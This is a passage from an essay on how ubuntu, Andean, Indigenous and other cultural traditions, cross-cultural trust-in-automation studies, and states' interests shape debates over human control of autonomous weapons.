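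The fieldwork matters most, because without it nobody knows whether these communities would set different standards. Their answers may surprise critics of drones. For a 2018 study, the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed 167 people from North Waziristan, the Pakistani district that American drones struck most often, and many of them supported the strikes. Other researchers have recorded constant fear in the same area. Williams accepts that theory cannot predict what people there would say.

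Williams also overstates how narrow the debate is, writing that the idea of existing in relation with others is "completely absent" from it. Chengeta's *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* had opened with that idea five years earlier.

### Ubuntu

Ubuntu means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. Its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. On this relational account, persons, and their authority and responsibility, exist through relationships and not before them. Ubuntu is also an ideal, since someone can be more or less of a person depending on how they treat others.

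The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011) gives an unusually exact version, which he presents as his own construction from southern African ideas, not as a description of what any one people believed. He defines community as identity combined with solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and work towards shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other out of sympathy. Either can exist without the other, as when workers and managers identify with the same firm but show no solidarity, or when a donor gives anonymously.

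Metz wants people to honour such relationships rather than produce as many of them as possible. If the goal were to produce as many as possible, a doctor would be allowed to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save three others, because more relationships would survive. He bases human dignity on the capacity for community, which people keep even in solitary confinement or after behaving badly.

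The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) introduces a paper in which Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decision-making are violations of relational personhood. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi treats personhood as a state that people maintain by serving their community. They can lose it by damaging social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it.

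The difference between Metz and Mhlambi could matter in war. If people can lose their personhood, an army might decide that its enemies have lost theirs and feel free to hunt them with machines. Mhlambi does not intend this, but the danger has some basis in how people have used the word "ubuntu". Metz notes that southern Africans often call people without ubuntu "animals". Chengeta recalls that in the 1970s, during Zimbabwe's independence struggle, the word stood for a humanism that only black people were supposed to have. By 1980 it had widened to include everyone, and Chengeta now uses it to argue against treating even an enemy like vermin. Metz's version of dignity is the safer basis for rules about weapons because nobody can lose it by behaving badly.

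Metz argues that violence is justified only when it is necessary to protect innocent victims of unjustified violence, and he applies this principle to the police. Extended to armies, which is an inference from his account, the principle is stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers attack sleeping enemy soldiers and accepts some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. But it doesn't obviously rule out autonomous weapons, because a machine that stopped only people who were firing rockets at a town could satisfy it.

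### From dignity to a share in decisions

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should be forbidden, even if they come to choose targets better than soldiers do. In his view, whoever programs such a weapon decides in the abstract that certain people will die, much as a legislature does when it makes the death penalty mandatory and leaves judges no room to consider the individual case. A human attacker can also decline to make a lawful attack, as the German pilot Franz Stigler did in December 1943 when he escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down.

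Heyns calls this an African perspective but mentions Ubuntu in a footnote, as support for a right to dignity. Williams objects that this uses Ubuntu merely to help formulate a legal right, when Ubuntu could raise doubts about whether a legal order built on individual rights can cope with autonomous weapons at all. The objection is fair, since a Catholic could accept most of Heyns's argument about dignity without relying on Ubuntu. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) describes a similar pattern across AI ethics, where writers list familiar problems and offer Ubuntu as a counterpoint without showing how it changes the analysis.

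Ubuntu changes the analysis when applied to political power. Metz argues that people who share a way of life must also share power, so citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence collective decisions. Chengeta cites the Zimbabwean author Samkange's maxim that a king owes his powers to the will of the people under him. Applied to machines, these ideas suggest that the people who have to live with a system should help decide whether and how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* makes a related argument about civilian AI, that imported rules often assume strong regulators and a domestic AI industry, and that African governance has to deal directly with power and participation.

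Heyns comes close to the idea of collective control through a different argument. His main fear is that humanity will lose control over the use of algorithms in war as a whole, because each individual use looks reasonable. He compares this with landmines, which an army could conceivably use lawfully in a particular case but which should be banned because the risk of misuse is so high. Suchman's *l/legal War* (2025) also extends meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

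### Andean and other Indigenous accounts

*Sumac kawsay*, Quechua for something like "good living" or "life in fullness", means living in balance with other people and with *Pachamama*, the earth understood as a living being. Williams uses both concepts to illustrate a view in which people's agency and moral standing come from their relationships with other people and other living things. On this view, a weapon that poisons a river harms a member of the community, though a lawyer might record the harm as damage to property or the environment.

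Ecuador wrote *sumac kawsay* into its constitution in 2008. The constitution also gives rights to nature and lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce them, for example on behalf of a river. These rights have not always restrained the state. In 2013 the government opened part of the Yasuní national park to oil drilling, and voters decided to stop it only ten years later.

Indigenous researchers and artists from North America, the Pacific, New Zealand and Australia have applied ideas of kinship to AI. They met in Honolulu in 2019 and published the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper the next year. The work grew partly out of *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay in which Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite reject treating AI as a tool or slave under a human master. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota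 traditions in which kinship includes nonhumans, and ask what people and machines would owe each other as relatives. Kite extends these obligations to the stones and metals that computers are made from. The position paper doesn't claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples, and it asks designers to start from the community of a particular place.

Kinship with a machine still allows people to control it, since parents restrain children and people take the car keys from a drunk cousin. As in Confucian role ethics, duties depend on the relationship. But an army could misuse the idea by blaming a weapon as a family might blame a troublesome relative. Kinship is more useful if it adds to the duties of the people who make and use a machine without removing any.

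### Authority to control

The CARE principles, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019, turn collective control of Indigenous data into a working rule. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples govern how others collect and use data about them, their lands and their knowledge. It includes free, prior and informed consent, which a community gives without pressure, before the work begins and knowing what the work involves.

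Individual consent can fail to protect a group. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers for what they believed was diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the work on origins contradicted the tribe's own account. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the blood. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of its data from the start. It collected hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers, refused to hand the recordings to outside companies, built its own speech recognition software and set licence terms to ensure that use of the data benefits Māori.

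This is much the same as control over a machine, except that a community exercises it. The principles concern data, not weapons, but targeting systems depend on data about people and places, such as phone records and patterns of daily movement. A village that governed those data would have some control over any weapon that relied on them. This extension of the principles is an inference, and an army at war would be unlikely to respect the village's control voluntarily.

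### What communities could decide

Extended to autonomous systems, the CARE rule would give affected communities, as well as operators, a say in where and how a system is used. For example, residents of a border district might accept a surveillance drone on condition that it carries no weapons, avoids the school and deletes its recordings after a week. They would also need a way to check that the operator keeps to these terms and to end the arrangement if the operator breaks them.

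Armies have accepted outside approval before. In April 2012 the United States agreed that an Afghan committee would review in advance night raids by special forces. But no army will ask an enemy town for permission to attack it, so a community there can influence the weapon only indirectly, through treaties, courts or a government that represents it. Community control therefore suits policing, peacekeeping and operations in a friendly country much better than it suits an invasion.

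Even in a friendly country, someone has to speak for the community. Pakistan's government publicly condemned American drone strikes, but its former president Pervez Musharraf admitted in 2013 that he had secretly approved a few. He probably did not speak for the people of Waziristan. Local leaders may also disagree with each other. In Canada, elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en people signed agreements for a gas pipeline that many of their hereditary chiefs opposed. Residents living under an armed group may not dare to say what they think.

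One reply is that every form of representation has this problem, including the parliaments that authorise wars. Metz adds that community, as he defines it, is not whatever the majority wants or the group's customs prescribe. A village council that accepted a dangerous weapon because it would fly mainly over a despised minority would fail his test. Oyowe doubts that a theory that places moral value in relationships can secure individual freedom and rights. Metz replies that Oyowe misreads how he derives rights from Ubuntu. Metz's distinction between honouring relationships and maximising them answers part of the worry, but a real council would still need written protections for people who disagree with it.

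Blame is a harder problem, because a relational account could easily spread responsibility over a whole society. Heyns warns that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is". South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission shows that a relational approach can still hold individuals responsible. The interim constitution that gave the commission its legal basis called for ubuntu instead of victimisation, and relational thinking changed whom the perpetrators had to face and what they had to do. But the commission considered amnesty for named individuals, who had to disclose fully their politically motivated acts, and it refused most of the roughly 7,000 applications. Some victims' families, including that of the murdered activist Steve Biko, objected that amnesty denied them justice.

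A relational account may do better when no individual is to blame. Complex systems sometimes fail even though everyone did their job properly, and a court may then find nobody to convict. The group that benefited from the system can still owe the victims an explanation, compensation and a change in its practice. But the group's duty should add to individual responsibility rather than replace it, or armies would have a reason to call every failure a system failure.

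Consultation also takes time. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds to respond. A community can therefore control a system used in such situations only beforehand, by deciding where it may operate and what it may attack, and afterwards, by reviewing its record and withdrawing consent. This resembles Devitt's advance control directive, except that the people at risk help to write the instructions. During the attack, a program or a person following limits still makes the decision, as they would under the operator's own rules.

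### What African and Latin American bodies have said

African regional institutions have sometimes used communal ideas when discussing autonomous weapons. In a 2015 commentary on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for meaningful human control over machines that select human targets or use force. Heyns notes that the commission based its broad understanding of the right to life on "widely shared communal values", under which the value of one person's life is tied to the value of other people's lives. In a 2021 resolution on AI and robotics, the commission named ubuntu among the African values that global rules should take into account.

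Governments have mostly used ordinary legal language. In the Belén communiqué of February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, with prohibitions, regulations and meaningful human control. They referred to international law, ethics, individual accountability and state responsibility, but not to *sumac kawsay* or *Pachamama*. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration in September 2023, and West African states meeting in Freetown in April 2024 called for a binding treaty.

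Williams finds the same pattern at the CCW talks. Brazil stressed full compliance with the law of war, Cuba wanted to ban weapons that could not comply, and South Africa warned of indiscriminate systems. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for accountability and a binding instrument. Williams takes this to show that non-Western officials have to argue within Western terms. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that diplomats at a conference on the law of war use the legal terms that other states already accept. Many may also agree with the law. Chengeta notes that few African states took part in most of the early UN meetings, so African ideas were missing partly because few Africans were there to present them.

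### The drone and the people beneath it

In the test case of the drone that loses its link near bystanders, consulting local people might have prevented the problem. They might have said that drivers bring broken vehicles of this type to a certain yard, or that families walk past it to the well. The commander could then have excluded the yard from the search area. If the enemy holds the village, the commander cannot safely ask the villagers, but refugees or an allied local government may know.

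Nobody can consult the villagers once the link is down. Metz's principle would let the commander use force against a rocket crew if necessary to protect a town, but the bystanders have attacked nobody, so the drone should not fire. If it kills them anyway, a relational account would require the commander to face their families, explain what the software could and could not detect, and make amends.

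The people in the town are also a community, and they may want the drone to attack before the rockets hit their homes. If affected people should have a say, both groups have a claim. The CARE principles do not specify whose claim prevails when a weapon protects one community by endangering another.

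## What surveys and experiments show about cultural differences

Old texts and army manuals show what authorities taught, but not whether people today want different things from machines. Several teams have studied this across cultures with surveys and experiments, mostly on students or members of online survey panels. They found differences between groups, but people within each group usually differed from one another much more.

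### Control or connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, started from two views of the self in cultural psychology. The independent view sees a person as separate from others and acting on the world from inner goals, while the interdependent view sees a person as connected to other people and the surroundings, and adjusting to them. Earlier research had found the independent view more common among European Americans, the interdependent view more common in China, and a mixture of the two among African Americans. Ge and colleagues reasoned that people who expect to shape their surroundings would want to control AI, while those who expect to be shaped by them would care more about feeling connected to it.

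They first tested the premise by asking 373 people to choose among seven pictures of arrows running between a person and the environment. A 7 meant the person should ideally influence the environment strongly, and a 1 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about one imagined future AI system, such as one that runs a home or monitors endangered animals. None of the systems was a weapon. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does and, separately, to feel connected to it. They then chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are shares of respondents, calculated from the published averages for three of those pairs.

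| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI to set the terms on which it interacts with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The groups differed least about control. Group membership accounted for about 5% of the variation in how important people considered control, 17% for connection, and 33% for the nine choices combined. The Chinese average for control was well above the middle of the scale, so Chinese respondents also cared about controlling AI. African Americans valued control about as much as European Americans did but wanted more connection, which suggests that a person can want both.

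The samples were small and not well matched. The Chinese respondents were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and more of them were men (70% versus 46%). A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the checks. But the study measured control and connection with only a single question each, about a system that doesn't exist.

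### How much two groups overlap

A statistically significant difference between averages can make two groups sound like two kinds of people. The control question shows how misleading that can be. The European American and Chinese averages are 0.49 points apart, and answers within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 0.92. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the standardised difference, d:

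d = (4.21 − 3.72) / 0.92 ≈ 0.53

If the answers in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the share of the curves that overlaps would be

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2) = 2 × Φ(−0.27) ≈ 0.79

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. About 79% of the two distributions would therefore coincide. Someone who knew only a person's answer to this question, and had to guess which of the two groups the person came from, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

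These figures are approximate because answers on a five-point scale don't form smooth curves. The same calculation gives an overlap of roughly 56% for connection and 42% for the nine choices combined, which indicates large differences by the standards of social psychology. A company designing a companion robot would have reason to take those differences seriously, but the control result is little reason to build a different stop button for China.

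### Chatbots, and the claim about Japanese robots

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) also found more interest in connection with chatbots among East Asians in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, which reports two studies with 1,659 participants in all. In the first, 675 university students imagined a conversation with a chatbot or a person. Students of East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the person, than students of European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with someone else bonding with a chatbot. The second study found similar differences between adults living in China or Japan and adults living in the United States.

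East Asian participants were more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, and this tendency statistically explained the difference in attitudes. It may not have caused the difference, since people who like chatbots may come to see them as more human. Enjoying a machine's company is also weak evidence of how much someone wants to control it.

Journalists and some roboticists have long made the stronger claim that the Japanese welcome robots while Westerners fear them. They attribute this to Shinto, in which spirits can dwell in rivers, trees and sometimes manufactured things. Ge and colleagues quote Kohei Ogawa's remark that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". Supporters also point to Buddhist temple services for broken Aibo robot dogs, and to Astro Boy, the heroic robot of a comic that began in 1952.

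The evidence that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots is mixed. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the sample came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts, so it doesn't represent any of these countries well. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using tests of automatic associations as well as stated opinions. Both groups associated pleasant things more readily with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. These studies are old, and newer results from Folk and colleagues suggest a real difference in attitudes to chatbots. But that difference appeared in Chinese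 participants too, and few people in China practise Shinto, so Shinto alone probably doesn't explain it.

Animism is also a poor explanation because it could predict fear of robots. Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, household tools that acquire a spirit after long service and sometimes take revenge on owners who threw them away. If the Japanese were afraid of robots, people would probably cite these stories to explain it.

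Economic explanations fit the spread of robots at least as well as cultural ones. Japanese manufacturers bought industrial robots when they were short of workers, and the government promoted the industry. South Korea, which has no Shinto tradition of its own, now has more robots per factory worker than Japan. Selma Šabanović argues in *Inventing Japan's 'Robotics Culture'* (2014) that Japanese roboticists have helped create the idea of a national robot culture by using tradition to explain and promote their work.

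People elsewhere get attached to machines too. Ge and colleagues mention a funeral at NASA for a Mars rover, and American bomb-disposal soldiers have named their robots and mourned their loss. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on fieldwork in a Japanese care home, the anthropologist James Wright found that care robots made extra work for the staff, who eventually stopped using them. Any general willingness to accept robots did not make these ones useful.

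### Dignity, face and honour

Wright's care workers show why it matters to observe what people do with a machine as well as ask what they think of it. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports results from a target-finding task given to students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. A 2020 paper by Chien, Lewis and colleagues covers a route-planning task that the same 360 students did in the same sessions. Because both papers describe one experiment, their results are not independent evidence. The results are also dated, since the automation consisted of an alarm and a route planner, and the students had never used a modern AI assistant.

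The predictions came mostly from a theory by the psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen, which distinguishes three kinds of culture. In a dignity culture, people's worth comes from within and others cannot take it away. Courts enforce agreements, so people tend to trust strangers until they have a reason not to. In a face culture, people's worth depends on how well others think they fill their place in a stable hierarchy. Institutions monitor behaviour, so people can cooperate without much trust. In an honour culture, people have to claim respect and defend it, hierarchies are unstable and the law offers less protection, so trust grows slowly. Chien and colleagues took the United States as an example of a dignity culture, Taiwan of a face culture and Turkey of an honour culture.

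Chien and colleagues also used power distance, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people in a society accept unequal power. The United States scored 40, Taiwan 58 and Turkey 66. They expected people who are used to deferring to superiors to treat a machine's advice as coming from an authority.

Each country supplied 120 students, who supervised five simulated drones for two ten-minute sessions. In the route-planning task, they had to keep the drones from colliding or entering danger zones. Chien and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

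- no automated help;
- a display that highlighted a predicted conflict on the map and left the new route to the student;
- a planner that offered a new route at the click of a button but did not show the conflict or the route in advance;
- the planner and the highlighting together.

The conflict detector was right 90% of the time, and the planner's routes always worked. Students in all three countries trusted the planner least when the display didn't show the conflict it was solving. In that version, the Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.25 proposed routes, while the Americans and Turks accepted about 5.5. When the display also highlighted the conflict, so that students could see the reason for each proposal, acceptance rose in every country and the differences between countries were no longer statistically significant. The Turkish students still reported less trust.

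In the target-finding task, software marked suspected targets in red or yellow, depending on its confidence, and used green to indicate that there was probably no target. Students could wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding whether to attack. The table gives the main predictions from both tasks.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Americans start with the most trust in automation and Turks with the least | Held: 3.69 for the US, 3.48 for Taiwan and 3.26 for Turkey, out of 5 |
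| Taiwanese students accept unexplained advice more readily | Held for the route planner |
| Turkish students accept unexplained advice less often than both other groups | Half held: less often than the Taiwanese, with no clear difference from the Americans |
| Turkish and Taiwanese students check the machine's work more than Americans | Failed: the Turks checked least, at 42% of targets, against 48% for the Americans and 51% for the Taiwanese |
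| Turkish students are slow to rely on the machine again after its first error | Failed: they relied on it about as much as the Taiwanese |
| Information about the machine's purpose affects Taiwanese trust most | Not supported |

Chien and colleagues report the third prediction as confirmed, but only after changing it from whether Turkish students would comply with the automation to whether they trusted it. The results also fit power distance badly. Turkish students accepted the planner's unexplained routes least often, although Turkey has the highest power distance score and its students should therefore have deferred to the planner most.

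Chien and colleagues call the Taiwanese participants' behaviour "automation bias", which also seems unfair. Accepting every proposed route would have prevented all collisions between drones but added a few unnecessary detours. The Taiwanese participants came closest to doing this, so they may have judged the machine well.

In the target task, country mattered much less than the software's reliability, which accounted for about 77% of the variation in how often students agreed with its alarms, compared with 0.3% for country. Country accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, with Turkish students finding fewer targets. This might be because they used computers less, about 18 hours a week compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. Field of study might also explain it, since the Americans studied information science and the others business. The statistical tests appear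 to treat each student's two sessions as coming from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

A newer and much larger experiment also suggests that experience matters. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. The experiment tested a different theory, so it is not a replication. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If that pattern is general, some apparent differences between national cultures may reflect differences in how much people have used AI.

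### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of public opinion on military uses of AI. Early in 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

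The six uses differ in whether the system takes part in killing and in how much it does without a person, a distinction that the phrase "killer robots" conflates. The averages below are unweighted means of the nine national figures.

| | AI analyses information | AI recommends what to do | AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | finding enemy supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | suggesting safe evacuation routes: 5.15 | controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 |
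| Lethal | identifying targets for future air strikes: 5.05 | suggesting ways to attack during combat: 4.92 | detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

Moving from analysis to action lowered approval by 0.17 points for non-lethal uses and by 0.54 points for lethal ones. Respondents therefore objected mainly to the combination of killing and autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. It averaged 5.06 in Taiwan, 4.98 in China and 4.31 in the United States.

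The public is probably more uneasy than these numbers suggest. The lethal autonomous system in the question is a "defence system", and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. The question about jamming drones doesn't specify that no human is involved, so some respondents may have imagined a pilot. The share of respondents who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses also ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to do this. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically for their main models, but the national averages above come only from people who answered.

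About 5% of the total variation in support for military AI lay between countries, and about 95% lay between people in the same country. The figure comes from dividing the variance between countries by the total:

0.079 / (0.079 + 1.57) ≈ 0.048

The variance between countries, that 5%, fell by almost half when Jungherr and colleagues accounted for individual attitudes and demographics, so not all of it is cultural. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force. China and Taiwan had the most favourable views of AI in general and the highest support for its military use.

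The survey had no questions about Confucian ideas, so it can't show whether a shared Confucian heritage explains the high support in China and Taiwan. The military threat to Taiwan might explain its answers, but Finland has a long border with Russia and its support was the second lowest of the nine. Still, in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI.

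The moral belief that machines should not make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it predicted opposition to the autonomous lethal system. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with most survey statements, whether they praise AI or warn against it.

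### Translation, behaviour and the missing officers

These studies use nationality or ethnicity as a crude measure of culture. In Ge and colleagues' data, European and African Americans differed by 0.5 points on connection, which a single American average would have hidden. That is not much less than the 0.7-point difference between African Americans and Chinese respondents. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they had no validated way to measure whether an individual student held dignity, face or honour values, so other differences between the three universities could have produced their results.

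Translation can create or hide differences. Jungherr and colleagues' questionnaire was written in German, translated into English, and then translated from English into the other languages. One statement in it is that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. For "control", the French and German versions use *contrôle* and *Kontrolle*, which are ambiguous in the same way. The Finnish version uses *valvonta*, which normally means supervision. The mainland Chinese version uses *renli kongzhi*, where *renli* usually means manpower, while the Taiwanese version refers to control by humans.

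In this case the wording seems to have made little difference in Europe. Agreement averaged 6.12 out of 7 in Finland, 6.13 in Britain and 6.17 in Germany, even though supervision is arguably a weaker demand than control. It was 5.71 in Taiwan and 5.49 in China, where the unusual wording could account for some of the gap. Answers to other questions are hard to compare across countries even when the translation is perfect. The scale for general views of AI includes a question about whether it helps parties communicate with voters, which can hardly mean the same thing in a one-party state. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise their army in a survey. Jungherr and colleagues' own checks suggest that comparisons of national averages are approximate.

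Most of these researchers measured what people said they wanted, which can be a poor guide to what they do. In the target-finding task, the Turkish students said they trusted the software least, yet they were the least likely to check its work. They needed more encouragement than other participants to supervise the software, but a survey alone would have suggested they needed less.

Few military officers take part in this research. Students in a twenty-minute drone simulation risk nothing, and members of online panels will probably never command anyone. Officers train for years in when to defer and when to object, and they are accountable for the result. Their training could widen national differences if each army teaches its own doctrine, or narrow them if allied armies exercise together and buy the same equipment.

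Most of the exceptions cover only one country. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed hundreds of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about autonomous weapons. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed colleagues at American war colleges and found that they could support the use of an AI-enabled weapon without trusting it. Lim's counts of articles in the Chinese army's newspaper cannot show how Chinese officers would act if a machine recommended a target and they had only seconds to decide.

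## Whether states' positions on autonomous weapons follow culture or interest

One explanation of why diplomats disagree about international rules on autonomous weapons is that they come from different traditions. A government whose army runs on orders and reports would mean something different by "control" from a government whose army practises mission command, and would negotiate accordingly. The rival explanation is that governments have a strategic interest in rules that restrain their opponents and spare their own weapons, and choose concepts that serve this interest.

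If tradition matters most, countries that share a religion, a philosophy or a way of commanding troops would take similar positions on autonomous weapons and keep them even if the military balance changes. If interest matters most, the countries that build these weapons would resist binding rules however little else they share, and their positions would change as their arsenals and rivals change.

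An analyst can find some interest behind almost any position after the fact, so a fair test of interest against culture needs a narrower definition of interest. Here, a state has an interest in resisting binding rules if it develops or sells weapons that the rules would restrict.

### Who resists binding rules

Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed any work towards a treaty at the CCW talks in 2018. They have no common religion or philosophy, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018) noted that all of them except Australia were among the states doing most to develop autonomy in weapons.

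Russia and the United States are the hardest case for the view that tradition explains states' positions. Their armies teach very different methods of command, but their diplomats reach much the same conclusion, that existing law is enough. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares the two countries with China. Russia has called regulation premature, arguing that autonomous weapons are a future technology and that existing systems fall outside the debate. Yet its experts have cited experience with existing systems to show how precise autonomy can be.

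The American position has also changed over time. In 2013 American diplomats saw "value in discussing" fully autonomous weapons at the CCW. As the Pentagon turned from counterterrorism to competition with China and Russia, the diplomats talked more about the weapons' benefits and were less open to criticism of them. The army's doctrine of mission command did not change in a way that would explain this, so interest explains the shift better than culture does.

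Pairs of countries with something important in common provide another test.

| What the pair shares | Has sought a ban or binding rules | Has resisted them |
|---|---|---|
| British settler history and military customs | New Zealand | Australia |
| Armies descended from the British Indian Army | Pakistan | India |
| Muslim majority | Iraq | Turkey |
| NATO doctrine | Belgium | United States |
| Confucian heritage | China, for a narrow class of weapons | South Korea |

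In most rows, the country on the right has the larger stake in building or selling such weapons. Turkey, for example, makes the Kargu-2, a drone that may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control, though its manufacturer denies that it can do so. Turkey's statements at the CCW talks in September 2026 fit its interests as an exporter. It said that the talks should not lead to a binding instrument, and that nothing in their report should restrict legitimate industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. But the pairs are hand-picked, and a proper test would compare all 128 parties to the convention.

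India's position fits an explanation based on interest well. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its ambassador asked for more time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". The ambassador cited neither *dharma* nor Kautilya. India also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which called for a ban in 2018, so members' shared history of resisting great powers has not produced a shared policy. The movement's members mostly argue in legal terms, as have African and Latin American regional bodies. Sri Lanka told the CCW's expert group that guilt for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, and that courts would struggle to convict a commander if control became purely technical.

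Interest explains other cases less well. Norway wants a binding instrument even though it makes missiles and borders Russia. Ukraine is fighting a war in which software guides many drones over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Yet Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Perhaps Ukraine wants to please its European backers, or expects a treaty to permit such guidance. But the narrower definition of interest was meant to exclude interests found after the fact, as these are.

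### China's ban

China is a major developer that has called for a ban. In a 2018 paper, it gave the weapons it had in mind five features:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

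If a weapon must have all five features, a working stop button is enough to take it outside the ban. The fourth feature describes a weapon that is already unlawful, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. Few armies would want a weapon like this, so China would give up very little. China's ban would not cover the drone that loses its radio link near bystanders. Nobody can stop the drone while the link is down, but it attacks only one type of vehicle and doesn't learn.

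The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China has consistently told the expert group that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. If that demand applies only to weapons that meet the narrow definition by having all five features, it would restrict China little.

Bode and colleagues attribute China's support for a ban mainly to its fear of the United States. Chinese analysts watched American forces defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and later use drones across the Middle East, and many concluded that the United States was ahead in military AI and robotics. Chinese diplomats have warned that advanced states could use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Their model for a ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the lasers before armies had used them widely. China has since built its own arsenal of drones,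 and Bode and colleagues, who attended the talks, saw no great urgency in its delegation.

Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence about autonomous weapons to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. They argue that each produces its own idea of how much autonomy a machine should have, so China has no single, settled view. A diplomat may gain from supporting a ban while an engineer gains from a more capable drone, and both can be sincere.

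This explanation is more convincing than one that treats the Chinese state as a single calculating actor, but it is hard to test. A cynical government would behave in much the same way, winning goodwill by supporting a ban that spared its own weapons. Records of arguments between Chinese ministries might show which explanation is right, but outsiders seldom see them. The Party's insistence on absolute control of its army may also have played some part, though that link is an inference, and American generals would presumably also fear a weapon nobody can stop.

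### How existing weapons set the standard

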